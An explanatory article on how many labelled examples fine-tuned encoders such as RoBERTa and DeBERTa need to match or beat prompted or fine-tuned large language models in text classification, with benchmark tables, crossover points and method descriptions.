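# How many labelled examples large and small language models need for text classification

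## The models, the ways of using labels, and how labels are counted

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. A spam filter uses two classes. In multiclass classification there are three or more, and each text belongs to exactly one. For example, a library might sort the abstracts of scientific papers into seven fields: physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, computing, economics and psychology. Researchers use similar tasks as benchmarks, such as the science-topic tasks in Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, which have between 7 and 53 classes.

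A classifier usually learns such a task from labelled examples, here abstracts that somebody has read and marked with the right field. Labelling takes time, and in medicine or law it takes an expert, so the number of labels a method needs often determines whether anyone can use it. The established method trains a fairly small language model on the labels. Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, an alternative has been to describe the task in plain words to a much larger model and give it few labels or none. This raises the questions of how many labels the small model needs to catch up, and whether the large model would do better still with those same labels.

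### Encoders and large language models

Both kinds of model are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. The two kinds of model differ in which other tokens contribute to each update.

An encoder computes each token's vector from the whole text, on both sides of the token. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). They first pretrained it, meaning that they trained it on unlabelled text before giving it any task. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*,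 2019) dropped this second exercise, trained for longer and used 160 GB of text instead of BERT's 16 GB. Their encoder, RoBERTa, comes in a base version with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights) and vectors of 768 numbers, and a large version with about 355 million parameters and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

A large language model (LLM) is usually a decoder, in which each token's vector depends only on the tokens to its left. It is pretrained to predict the next token, so its vectors can't include information from later tokens, which would reveal the answer. LLMs have about a billion parameters or more. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Edwards and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compares RoBERTa with LLMs that have 7 billion, 56 times as many as RoBERTa-base. GPT-3 has 175 billion. After pretraining, developers usually train an LLM further on written instructions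 paired with the expected output, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it.

The categories of small and large language models overlap somewhat in size. The largest version of DeBERTa, another encoder, has 1.5 billion parameters, while Flan-T5, which researchers often class as an LLM because it generates text, has a version with 780 million.

### Training a new output layer

An encoder produces one vector per token, and the library needs seven probabilities. Head-based fine-tuning gets from one to the other with a new output layer, the head. BERT places a special classification token in front of every text, and the final vector of that token, *h*, stands for the text as a whole. *EmotionX-HSU* (2019), which describes an emotion classifier based on BERT, gives the head in its standard form:

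$$p(c \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The matrix *W* has one row per class, and *b* has one number per class. Multiplying a row by *h* and adding the matching number from *b* gives that class a raw score. Softmax then takes the exponential of each raw score and divides it by the sum of all seven exponentials, so the results add up to 1. With seven fields and 768 dimensions, *W* holds 7 × 768 = 5,376 new weights, and *b* adds 7 more.

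In each training step, the software computes the probabilities for a small batch of labelled abstracts and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of each correct field as the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly, including the 5,383 new ones and the 125 million old ones, in the direction that lowers the loss.

The new numbers start out random. The row for physics has no connection with the word "physics", so training would run exactly as before if the library swapped the names of physics and economics throughout its labels. The model has to learn to tell the classes apart from the labelled abstracts alone. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times with different random heads and kept the run that scored best on held-out data.

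Logistic regression on frozen embeddings uses the same formula but keeps *h* fixed. The library runs each abstract through a pretrained model once, stores the resulting vector (the embedding) and fits only *W* and *b*. This takes very little computing. It also works with vectors from an LLM; GPT-3's have 12,288 numbers, so seven classes would need 86,016 weights. The choice of vector matters more here because training doesn't adapt it to the task. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector of BERT's classification token doesn't meaningfully summarize a sentence before fine-tuning, and practitioners tend to average the token vectors or use a model trained to produce embeddings.

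### Starting from the name of the class

Prompt-based fine-tuning does without the new layer. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, describe it as a pattern plus a verbalizer. The pattern turns the input into a text with a blank in it, say the abstract followed by "This paper is about ___." The verbalizer assigns each field a label word that could fill the blank. The probability of a class *y* is then the probability of its label word *V(y)*, which *Contrastive Learning for Prompt-Based Few-Shot Language Learners* (2022) writes, in effect, as

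$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{blank} = V(y) \mid \text{pattern}(x))$$

Suppose that RoBERTa, just after pretraining, gives "physics" a probability of 0.06, "chemistry" 0.02 and the other five label words a combined 0.02. The remaining 0.90 goes to the rest of the vocabulary. Le Scao and Rush compare the label words only with each other, so "physics" gets 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct label word more probable.

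This procedure adds no new weights. The output layer from pretraining already has a row for each of about 50,000 tokens, including "physics", and that row reflects every sentence in which the model was trained to predict the word. The classifier may therefore well beat chance before it is trained on any labelled examples. Each blank holds only one token, so "computing" is easier to use than "computer science". *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) automates the search for good prompts and also adds a few labelled examples to the input.

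Zero-shot prompting uses the class names but no labelled examples. The LLM's prompt contains an instruction, the seven names and the abstract. Edwards and Camacho-Collados let the model write an answer and check whether it matches one of the names. Another option is to read off the probability the model assigns to each name.

In-context learning adds labelled abstracts to the prompt, each with its field. No weights change, so every request must include the examples. This limits how many labels one can use. At 250 tokens per abstract, for example, four examples for each of seven fields take up 7,000 tokens. Edwards and Camacho-Collados also apply the term to zero-shot prompts. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) use the term only for prompts with labelled examples, which is the more useful sense for counting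 labels.

### Training a large model cheaply

An LLM can learn from labels by changing its weights too, but updating billions of them takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the pretrained weights and learn a small correction to some of them. Where a layer of the model has a weight matrix *W*₀ (nothing to do with the *W* of the head), they replace it with

$$W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

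*W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. A 768 × 768 matrix holds 589,824 weights, while *B* and *A* together hold 12,288 when *r* = 8. Correcting two such matrices in each of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers takes 294,912 trainable weights, which agrees with the 0.3 million that Hu and colleagues list for that model. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. QLoRA uses the same method but stores each frozen weight in 4 bits to save more memory.

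The random initial values of *A* are therefore harmless and unrelated to random class weights. Whether a class starts from its name depends on the output layer used with LoRA. LoRA works with either kind, so a reader cannot tell from "fine-tuned with LoRA" alone which kind was used.

| Way of using labels | What the labels change | Where a class starts |
|---|---|---|
| Head-based fine-tuning | all weights, including a new head | random weights |
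| Logistic regression on frozen embeddings | the head only | random or zero weights |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | the pretrained weights | its label word |
| Zero-shot prompting | nothing (there are none) | its name and any description |
| In-context learning | the prompt | its name, plus the examples |
| LoRA with a new head | the small matrices and the head | random weights |
| LoRA with label words | the small matrices | its label word |

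Typed decision models, a recent commercial product, also start from the label's name. The user trains nothing, but supplies a text, a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option without generating any text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, on 15 September 2026 (Tang and Zheng, *Typed Decision Models*, 2026), and Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft now offer the same interface. Because the number of options can change with every request, the model cannot have weights for a particular class. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) formally defines the model as one shared function that scores each option from its wording, taking the other options into account, followed by a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. Tang and Zheng trace the idea to the label-word methods above. TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM", but outsiders cannot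 check this because the company has not published Jev's architecture.

### Labels per class

Researchers mostly report the total number of labels, which is misleading when the number of classes varies. For the library, 200 labels are about 29 per class. For a customer-service system with 150 kinds of request, they are 1.3 per class. If those 200 were drawn at random and all 150 kinds were equally common, about 39 kinds would have no examples, and a head-based classifier could not learn them. Labels per class also differ widely among ordinary benchmarks. The multiclass datasets in Pecher and colleagues have 4, 6, 7 and 14 classes, so 100 labels are 25 per class on the first and about 7 on the last.

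Labels per class is an average, so a random sample of 200 abstracts might include 80 from medicine and 4 from economics. The reported count may also leave out validation labels, which researchers hold back to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Šuppa and Kopčan report 500 training labels as their main figure, but their prompt search uses another 376 to 1,000 for validation.

### Learning curves, crossovers and macro-F1

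A learning curve plots a model's test score against the number of training labels. Suppose an encoder on the seven fields scores 55 with 70 labels (10 per class), 66 with 140 (20 per class), 76 with 350 (50 per class) and 80 with 700 (100 per class). These figures are invented, but learning curves typically flatten in this way. If an LLM with a zero-shot prompt scores 72, its line is flat at that score because it uses no labels.

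The crossover is the number of labels from which the trained model scores higher on average. Here the encoder passes the LLM's score of 72 between 140 and 350 labels, and a straight line between those points puts the crossover at 266 labels, or 38 per class. Pecher and colleagues call this the break-even point. Because scores vary from run to run with the choice of examples and the random start, they add a stricter version, in which the encoder's mean minus one standard deviation must exceed the LLM's mean plus one standard deviation. If the encoder scores 76 ± 3 at 350 labels and the LLM scores 72 ± 2, the comparison is 73 against 74, and the encoder falls short. If the encoder scores 80 ± 2 at 700 labels, the comparison is 78 against 74, and it meets the stricter requirement.

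The score is often macro-F1, the average of F1 over the classes. For each class, precision is the share of the items the classifier assigns to that class that belong there, recall is the share of the class's true members that it finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, if 15 of 1,000 test abstracts are from economics, and the classifier assigns 5 abstracts to economics and gets 3 right, then precision for economics is 0.6, recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.3. If the other six fields each have an F1 of 0.90, macro-F1 is 0.81. The 12 missed economics abstracts lower accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, by only 1.2 percentage points. So a method that needs many labels for rare classes can have high accuracy but low macro-F1.

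### Two questions that are easy to mix up

One way to compare small and large models is to find the crossover, the number of labels a small trained model needs to overtake a large untrained one. "Untrained" means that the large model's weights have not been changed for the task, so the term covers both zero-shot prompting and in-context learning. Another way is to train both models on the same labels and see which scores higher. Both scores then rise as labels are added, and their curves may cross once, several times or never.

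Pecher and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in this literature to differences in set-up. Some researchers train the small model on the whole labelled dataset, compare it with a prompted LLM and find the small model ahead. Others give both models the same few examples, typically 4 to 32, and find the LLM ahead. Both results can hold for the same two models. In the invented figures above, the encoder trails the prompted LLM by 17 points at 70 labels and leads it by 8 at 700. Neither comparison includes a fine-tuned LLM. If the library also fine-tuned its LLM on the 700 labels and that model reached 84, the encoder would still beat the prompted LLM at 700 labels but not the fine-tuned one.

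## Benchmarks of a trained encoder against a prompted large model

On tasks that sort texts by topic or by kind of request, a small encoder has usually needed between 3 and 10 labels per class to outperform an LLM that works from the class names alone. With 4 to 14 classes, that can mean as few as 30 or 40 labels in total. The encoder needs many more labels for judgements such as sentiment, and on some tasks it never outperforms the LLM. The number needed also depends on which LLM is used and how its prompt uses the few labels it gets.

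Some comparisons cover only the two ends of the learning curve. Edwards and Camacho-Collados trained RoBERTa-large on either one label per class or the whole training set. With one label per class, RoBERTa-large averaged a micro-F1 of 16.2 on their multiclass tasks, while Flan-T5, with the same examples in its prompt, averaged 48.9. (Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every text gets exactly one class.) RoBERTa-large averaged 72.6 with the full training sets, which hold between 1,602 and 45,389 texts. It therefore overtook Flan-T5 somewhere between one label per class and several hundred, a range too wide to be much help in deciding how many texts to label.

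### Crossovers on eight datasets

Pecher and colleagues presented results for intermediate training-set sizes at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. They fine-tuned the encoders BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, each with a new output layer, on samples that started at one labelled example per class and grew in multiplicative steps, up to the full dataset where necessary. They compared these with six models that they prompted without training them on the task: Flan-T5-base, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-2 13B, LLaMA-3 8B and a model they call GPT-4. That model is actually the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model.

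The encoders were trained 100 times at each sample size, and the other methods were run 20 times, or 10 times for GPT-4o-mini. Every run used a new split of the data and a new sample of labels. The encoder runs also used a new randomly initialised classification head and a new training order, and the in-context learning runs used new prompt examples. The scores are macro-F1.

Four of the eight datasets have more than two classes. AG News has news stories on 4 topics, TREC has questions of 6 types, SNIPS has voice assistant requests of 7 kinds, and DBPedia has descriptions of things such as companies, animals and films in 14 categories. The table shows how many labelled examples the best encoder needs to beat the best model of each other kind, with the number per class in brackets. "Strict" marks the version of the comparison that also accounts for the spread between runs.

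| Dataset (classes) | Against zero-shot prompting | Against in-context learning | Against a generative model fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4) | 40 (10); strict 60 (15) | 300 (75); strict 800 (200) | 2,500 (625); strict: none |
| TREC (6) | 30 (5); strict 50 (8) | 250 (42); strict 600 (100) | 200 (33); strict 900 (150) |
| SNIPS (7) | 30 (4); strict 40 (6) | 50 (7); strict: none | 40 (6); strict: none |
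| DBPedia (14) | 40 (3); strict 40 (3) | 50 (4); strict 100 (7) | 100 (7); strict 500 (36) |

On the four datasets, a trained encoder overtakes zero-shot prompting with only 30 to 40 labelled examples in total. Because this total hardly varies, the number needed per class falls from 10 to 3 as the number of classes increases. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and the crossover points are round numbers, so the difference between 30 and 40 means little.

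The LLMs could probably have done better with a different prompt. Pecher and colleagues developed one prompt on Mistral-7B and used it for every model, and it listed the classes without defining them. For TREC, the options were "Expression", "Entity", "Description", "Human", "Location" and "Number". A person given only those names would also make mistakes. The encoders may have had room to improve too. They trained for at most 10 passes over the data, in batches of 4 or more texts, so with 40 labels they got only about 100 weight updates. Longer training might have lowered the crossover further.

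The paper's title puts the break-even point at 100 labels, which summarises a wide set of comparisons that includes the weaker LLMs. When the best trained model is compared with the best prompted one, the break-even point against zero-shot prompting averages 680 labels over all eight datasets, with a median of 195. The average is higher because one binary task needs 4,250. In the text, Pecher and colleagues give ranges of 10 to 500 labels against zero-shot prompting and 100 to 2,000 against in-context learning.

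Counting the spread between runs raises the number of labels the encoder needs by 100 to 200% on average. The increase is at most 20 labels against zero-shot prompting on the multiclass datasets, because a fixed prompt gives nearly the same score every time. It is much larger against in-context learning, where the score depends on which examples are in the prompt. On SNIPS, the encoder has the higher average score from 50 labels, but its range of scores still overlaps LLaMA-3's even with all 15,000. LLaMA-3 scores almost as high as the encoder on this dataset, so even a modest spread makes the ranges overlap.

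The strict crossover uses the standard deviation of single runs rather than the much smaller uncertainty of a mean over 100 runs. It therefore suits someone who will label one sample and train one model, since that model could lose by chance even where the encoder wins on average.

A test in eight languages points to a similar range for topics and requests. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) compared an encoder trained on 10 labels per class with zero-shot GPT-4 (June 2023 version). They trained the encoder with FastFit, a small-sample method that learns to place texts of the same class close together. The encoder beat GPT-4 by more than 5% on Bible sentences with 6 topics (60 labels) and on voice commands from 18 domains (180 labels). On the same commands divided into 60 intents (600 labels), the two scored about the same. The crossover was therefore below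 10 labels per class on the tasks with 6 and 18 classes, and near 10 on the task with 60.

### How the prompt moves the crossover

The crossover depends on the LLM's score as much as on the encoder's, and a few examples in the prompt can raise the LLM's score considerably. On TREC, they move the crossover from 30 labels to 250. Pecher and colleagues used as many examples as each model could take in and reported the best score reached with any number up to the budget. The best number was sometimes 2 examples per class and sometimes 100. Choosing it after seeing the scores slightly overstates the LLM's performance.

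On AG News, RoBERTa-base needed 300 labels to beat Flan-T5-base, which has about 250 million parameters, only twice as many as RoBERTa-base. It needed 100 labels (25 per class) to beat Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, and 50 (about 13 per class) to beat the group of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and GPT-4o-mini. Edwards and Camacho-Collados note that AG News was among the datasets used to tune Flan-T5 on instructions. That probably explains much of Flan-T5's lead over far larger models, so 50 is the better figure for how many labels RoBERTa needs to beat an LLM.

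In *Making LLMs Worth Every Penny*, Loukas, Stogiannidis and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the examples using Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 classes. Many of the classes are similar, such as a top-up that failed and one that the bank reversed. They used SetFit to adapt a version of the MPNet encoder that was already trained to produce sentence embeddings. SetFit trains on pairs of texts, bringing their vectors closer together if the texts share a class and moving them apart if they don't. It then fits an output layer on the resulting vectors. Pairing provides more training data from the same labels, since 5 labelled texts for each of the 77 classes make 385 texts but 73,920 possible pairs.

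| Labels per class (total) | MPNet trained on them | GPT-4 shown hand-picked examples | GPT-4 shown random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (77) | 57.4 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| 3 (231) | 76.7 | 83.1 | 74.2 |
| 5 (385) | 83.5 | – | – |
| 10 (770) | 88.1 | – | – |
| 20 (1,540) | 91.2 | – | – |
| about 130 (10,003) | 94.1 | – | – |

The scores are micro-F1, and the last row uses ordinary fine-tuning without SetFit. With 5 labelled examples per class, MPNet scores slightly higher than GPT-4's best result in the table. Loukas and colleagues summarize this as a rule of thumb for tasks with many classes: prompt an LLM when there are fewer than 5 labelled examples per class, and fine-tune an encoder when there are more.

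The number of labels per class at which a trained encoder overtakes GPT-4 depends on how the examples in GPT-4's prompt were chosen. With three random examples per class in the prompt, it is just under 3. The hand-picked prompt also contained three examples per class, 231 in total, but a hired expert chose them from 770 labelled examples, 10 per class. MPNet trained on 10 labels per class scores 88.1, five points more than GPT-4 with the expert's selection.

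A better prompt raises the crossover, the number of labels per class at which MPNet matches GPT-4. For each new question, Loukas and colleagues retrieved the most similar of the 231 examples and showed GPT-4 only those. With 20 similar examples, GPT-4 scored 87.7, which MPNet needs nearly 10 labels per class to match. The crossover in their results therefore ranges from 3 to 10 labels per class, for one encoder and one LLM on one dataset. They report single scores without a spread, and GPT-4's scores with retrieval are erratic (84.5 with 5 examples, 81.2 with 10), so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

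LLMs appear weaker partly because some of their answers are in the wrong format. In the zero-shot tests by Edwards and Camacho-Collados, 47% of LLaMA 1's answers and 10% of LLaMA 2's matched no class name and so counted as errors. Vajjala and Shimangaud also counted answers with added explanations as errors, and these made up as many as 10% of the answers from some open models.

Parsing failures were still lowering LLM scores in October 2026. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested the open LLM Qwen3.6-27B on CLINC-150, a set of virtual-assistant requests in 150 classes. The model scored 68.3% when it had to write its answer in a fixed format, largely because the parser rejected 160 of its 600 replies for adding a description to the option's name. It scored 91.2% when Rafe and Das instead read off the probability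 it assigned to each option. A benchmark that used only the written answers would have reported a far lower crossover for the same LLM.

An LLM can also reduce the number of human labels an encoder needs. Loukas and colleagues had GPT-4 write extra training questions. Adding 7 of these to 3 real ones per class raised MPNet's score from 76.7 to 81.6, though 10 real ones gave 88.1. With 17 generated questions per class, the score fell back to 78.8. Vajjala and Shimangaud trained classifiers only on texts that three LLMs had written. When sorting voice commands into 18 domains, logistic regression on the embeddings of about 13,500 such texts slightly outperformed zero-shot GPT-4, with human labels used only to check the result.

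### Tasks where the encoder needs far more labels

Pecher and colleagues got very different results on binary datasets than on multiclass ones. To beat zero-shot prompting, the encoders needed 350 labels (175 per class) to judge whether a review is positive, and the same number to judge whether two sentences mean the same or whether a sentence is grammatical. On BoolQ, where the model must answer a yes-or-no question from a passage, they needed 4,250 (2,125 per class). BERT failed to beat most of the other methods on BoolQ even with the full dataset. To beat in-context learning, the encoders needed 9,000 labels for the reviews, 5,000 for BoolQ, 500 for grammar and 375 for sentence pairs.

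Pecher and colleagues attribute the higher counts partly to the number of classes and partly to tasks that demand more understanding of language. Their datasets can't separate the two explanations, because all four multiclass tasks sort texts by topic, question type or intent, and none of the four binary tasks does. A few typical words are often enough to sort texts in these ways. A binary topic task, or an inference task with several classes, would have helped to separate the explanations.

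Results on tasks with three classes suggest that the kind of judgement matters a great deal. Vajjala and Shimangaud's fourth task was to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral. Neither 10 labels per class nor the whole training set of 1,839 tweets (613 per class) brought the encoder up to zero-shot GPT-4. On average over the eight languages, GPT-4 beat all three classifiers trained on all the labels. The best of these was logistic regression on embeddings, and the other two were a fine-tuned multilingual BERT and a fine-tuned LLM, Qwen2.5-7B.

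Rafe and Das found something similar with workplace requests that people had sorted into three levels of politeness. Logistic regression on embeddings from BGE-small, a small encoder, scored 58.0% using all the training labels. Jev, TypeSafe's typed decision model, scored 65.7% without any labels. A larger trained encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, beat both with 72.9%. But DeBERTa had little or no advantage over LLMs on two binary tasks. It scored 59.2% at predicting whether a conversation will turn into a personal attack and 58.6% at predicting whether a speaker holds a position of power, while the best LLMs without labels scored 58.8% and 63.4%. The texts may not contain enough information to answer those questions, in which case more labels would not help either kind of model.

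### The stronger models of 2026

The LLMs in most of these comparisons are old. Edwards and Camacho-Collados used LLaMA 1 and 2, Flan-T5 and, on a few datasets, GPT-3.5. Pecher and colleagues used models from 2022 to 2024, but none of the largest available then. LLMs have improved a great deal since, and a stronger LLM should raise the number of labelled examples a trained encoder needs to match it.

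Rafe and Das give the best measure of how much LLMs have improved, because they tested models of different ages on the same questions. Without labelled examples, Mistral-Small-24B, released in January 2025, classified at most 67.9% of Banking77 and 78.2% of CLINC-150 correctly. Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model of similar size, scored 82.1% and 94.2%. Rafe and Das tested no leading closed model, so these figures probably understate what an LLM could do without labelled examples in late 2026.

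The next table shows the models' accuracy on the multiclass tasks, in percent. Rafe and Das trained only the two encoders, using each task's own training data. The LLM column gives the best result among four open models, so it slightly favours the LLMs.

| Task (classes) | Best open LLM, no labels | Jev, no labels | BGE-small with logistic regression | DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
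| Politeness of requests (3) | 68.9 | 65.7 | 58.0 | 72.9 |
| Emotion, labelled by raters (6) | 60.6 | 60.4 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| Emotion, labelled by hashtag (6) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 67.5 | 93.8 |
| Banking77 (77) | 82.5 | 82.1 | 93.7 | 95.0 |
| CLINC-150 (150) | 94.2 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 95.3 |

On CLINC-150, training an encoder now gives almost no accuracy advantage over prompting a large model. Gemma-4-31B scored 1.2 points below an encoder trained on the whole training set, a difference that is not statistically significant with 600 test requests. A fine-tuned BERT-base scored 94.0%, marginally below Gemma. Somebody with this task could skip the labelling without losing much accuracy on ordinary requests. However, CLINC-150 has been public since 2019, so the LLMs' training data may have included it.

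On Banking77, by contrast, the stronger LLMs are still 12 points behind the trained encoder. Rafe and Das report no learning curve, but the one from Loukas and colleagues shows roughly how many labels an encoder needs to match the LLMs. MPNet scored 76.7 with 3 labels per class and 83.5 with 5, so it would reach the LLMs' score of 82.5 with a little under 5 per class, or about 360 in total. The comparison is loose, because Rafe and Das tested only 616 of the 3,080 questions and used a different prompt. Even so, it suggests that open LLMs of 2026 with no labels had reached only about the level of GPT-4 in 2023 with three hand-picked examples per class, and that an encoder could still overtake them with a few hundred labels.

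A better LLM doesn't raise the crossover equally on every task. Both datasets consist of short requests with many classes, yet the same models did well on one and much less well on the other. Progress in LLMs removes the need for labels when the class name makes clear what the annotators meant. If the labels follow a rule that isn't clear from the name, the LLM has to guess it, while the encoder can learn it from examples. In the extreme case, the hashtag emotions, DeBERTa reached 93.8% with training labels, while the best LLM without them got barely half the posts right.

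### What a crossover measures

In all these benchmarks, only the small model trains on the labels, so a crossover shows the benefit of that training. It provides very little evidence about whether a larger model learns more from each label.

Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned Flan-T5-base, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B to answer with the class name, using LoRA for the latter two (last column of the table). These models came close to their final score with only 10 labels. On AG News, the encoder needs 40 labels to overtake zero-shot prompting but 2,500 to overtake the fine-tuned models. On the binary review task, it needs 350 and 20,000 respectively. Much of the encoder's early lead in the other columns therefore came from being the only model trained on the task.

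These fine-tuned models are a poor test of size, though. The fine-tuned Flan-T5-base often matched or beat Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, which have nearly 30 times as many parameters. All three had also been trained on written instructions before fine-tuning, and they start from the names of the classes, while BERT and RoBERTa start from random class weights. The comparison also leaves out fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3 and GPT-4o-mini, which may be why, on TREC and SNIPS, the encoder needed slightly fewer labels to beat the fine-tuned models than to beat in-context learning. The gap on AG News may therefore have nothing to do with size, and could come from the output layer, the earlier instruction training or Flan-T5's previous exposure to the dataset.

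## Learning curves when both models are trained on the same labels

When an encoder and an LLM train on the same labels, the LLM usually scores higher, and its lead is largest when labels are scarce. With several hundred labels per class, the two often score about the same. But few researchers have plotted both curves, and the models they compare differ in more than size.

The data-labelling company Toloka ran an early comparison, *Text classification on extra small datasets*. It fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and GPT-3 Babbage, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, to sort abstracts of scientific articles into seven fields. The training sets had 200, 500 and 2,000 abstracts (29, 71 and 286 per class). Babbage did better than RoBERTa with 200 labels, and the gap narrowed as the number of labels grew. Toloka also prompted ChatGPT with seven example abstracts and with summaries of 56 others. ChatGPT did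 better than RoBERTa trained on 200 labels but worse than Babbage trained on the same number. With 500 labels, RoBERTa did better than ChatGPT.

Toloka's in-house test was small and used a single sample of each size. Toloka shows the scores only as images, and its text only ranks the models. The set-up may also have favoured Babbage, because RoBERTa read at most 256 tokens of each abstract and the average abstract has 274.

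### Five datasets with 3 to 150 classes

The most detailed learning curves come from Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They trained three models on samples of 100 labels and upwards:

- DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with about 434 million parameters, with a new output layer.
- Qwen3.5-4B, an open LLM with about 4 billion parameters, with QLoRA.
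- Logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which has no pretraining at all. TF-IDF counts the words and word pairs in a text and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts.

Qwen's prompt contains the text and a list of options, each with a letter, a name and a one-sentence description. Qwen is trained to answer with the letter of the correct option, so it keeps its pretrained output layer and can do the task to some extent before it is trained on any labelled examples. DeBERTa's input doesn't include the names or descriptions.

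Iqbal and colleagues compared all three with Jev, the typed decision model, which got the same names and descriptions but no labels. They say a model overtakes Jev at the smallest sample size where the 95% interval for its lead in macro-F1 lies above zero. The interval allows for chance in the test set and for variation between training runs (five per sample size, or three for Qwen). Each crossover in the table is a range, from the last size at which the model had not clearly overtaken Jev to the first at which it had. Labels per class are in brackets.

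| Dataset (classes) | Jev's macro-F1, no labels | DeBERTa-v3-large | TF-IDF with logistic regression | Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, hate speech (3) | 51.4 | 100–250 (33–83) | 500–1,000 (167–333) | at most 100 (33) |
| FPB, financial sentiment (3) | 75.2 | 250–500 (83–167) | not reached | at most 100 (33) |
| TREC-6, question types (6) | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 (167–417) | not reached | 500–2,500 (83–417) |
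| HWU64, home-assistant requests (64) | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 (39–78) | not reached | 500–2,500 (8–39) |
| CLINC150, virtual-assistant requests (150) | 97.8 | not reached | not reached | 500–2,500 (3–17) |

The ranges for Qwen are wide because Iqbal and colleagues trained it on sets of only three sizes: 100, 500 and 2,500 labels. They also drew straight lines between the measured points to estimate how many labels each model needs for its average score to first pass Jev's. The estimates for DeBERTa and Qwen are 765 and 150 labels on TREC-6, 4,180 and 368 on HWU64, and 12,400 and 1,820 on CLINC150. By these estimates, Qwen needed between a fifth and an eleventh as many labels as DeBERTa.

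DeBERTa needs more labelled examples in total when there are more classes, but not more per class. The number per class is highest on TREC-6, which has only six classes. Jev's score also affects how many examples DeBERTa needs, since 51.4 is much easier to beat than 97.8. Iqbal and colleagues point out that their five datasets can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of Jev's score.

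TREC-6 also shows that the crossover point depends heavily on the untrained model. DeBERTa needed about 765 labels to overtake Jev on this dataset, while the encoders that Pecher and colleagues tested needed 30 to overtake zero-shot LLMs. Most of the difference is probably because Jev is a newer model and got a sentence of explanation with each class name, while their LLMs got only the names.

Qwen and DeBERTa can be compared through their differences from Jev. With 100 labels, Qwen is 2.6 points below Jev on CLINC150 and 2.9 below on HWU64, while DeBERTa is 76.3 and 62.0 below. With 2,500 labels, Qwen is 0.4 points above Jev on CLINC150 and 3.6 above on HWU64, while DeBERTa is still 17.2 and 5.6 below. The next table gives Qwen's difference from Jev minus DeBERTa's at each training size they share, so a positive number means Qwen is ahead. Labels per class are in brackets.

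| Dataset (classes) | 100 labels | 500 labels | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (3) | +4.7 (33) | +1.2 (167) | −1.1 (833) |
| FPB (3) | +19.3 (33) | +3.2 (167) | +1.9 (833) |
| TREC-6 (6) | +10.3 (17) | +6.2 (83) | +0.3 (417) |
| HWU64 (64) | +59.1 (1.6) | +21.8 (8) | +9.2 (39) |
| CLINC150 (150) | +73.7 (0.7) | +42.2 (3) | +17.6 (17) |

Iqbal and colleagues give no intervals for these differences, so a lead of one or two points could be chance. It is still clear that the LLM leads on every dataset with 100 labels, that its lead shrinks on all of them with more labels, and that the two models are about level by 2,500 labels on the three datasets with few classes.

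### Why the gap is so wide with many classes

Most of the 74-point lead has little to do with how well either model learns from an example.

With 100 labels on CLINC150, 100 of the 150 classes have one training example each and the other 50 have none. DeBERTa cannot learn those 50 classes, but Qwen can use their names and descriptions, as it does for the other classes.

Qwen also had little left to learn on CLINC150, where it scored 93.9 before any training. Training on 100 labels raised its score by 1.3 points, on 500 by 3.1 and on 2,500 by 4.3. HateXplain is a better test of learning because Qwen began at only 44.1, well below Jev. It gained 14.3 points from 100 labels, but its score of 58.4 was only 4.7 points above DeBERTa's 53.7.

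Training on 100 labels raised Qwen's score on FPB by 20.1 points, but perhaps half of that gain came from adapting to the prompt format. Iqbal and colleagues used a format designed for another model, and before any training Qwen scored 9.6 points higher with a plain multiple-choice format than with theirs.

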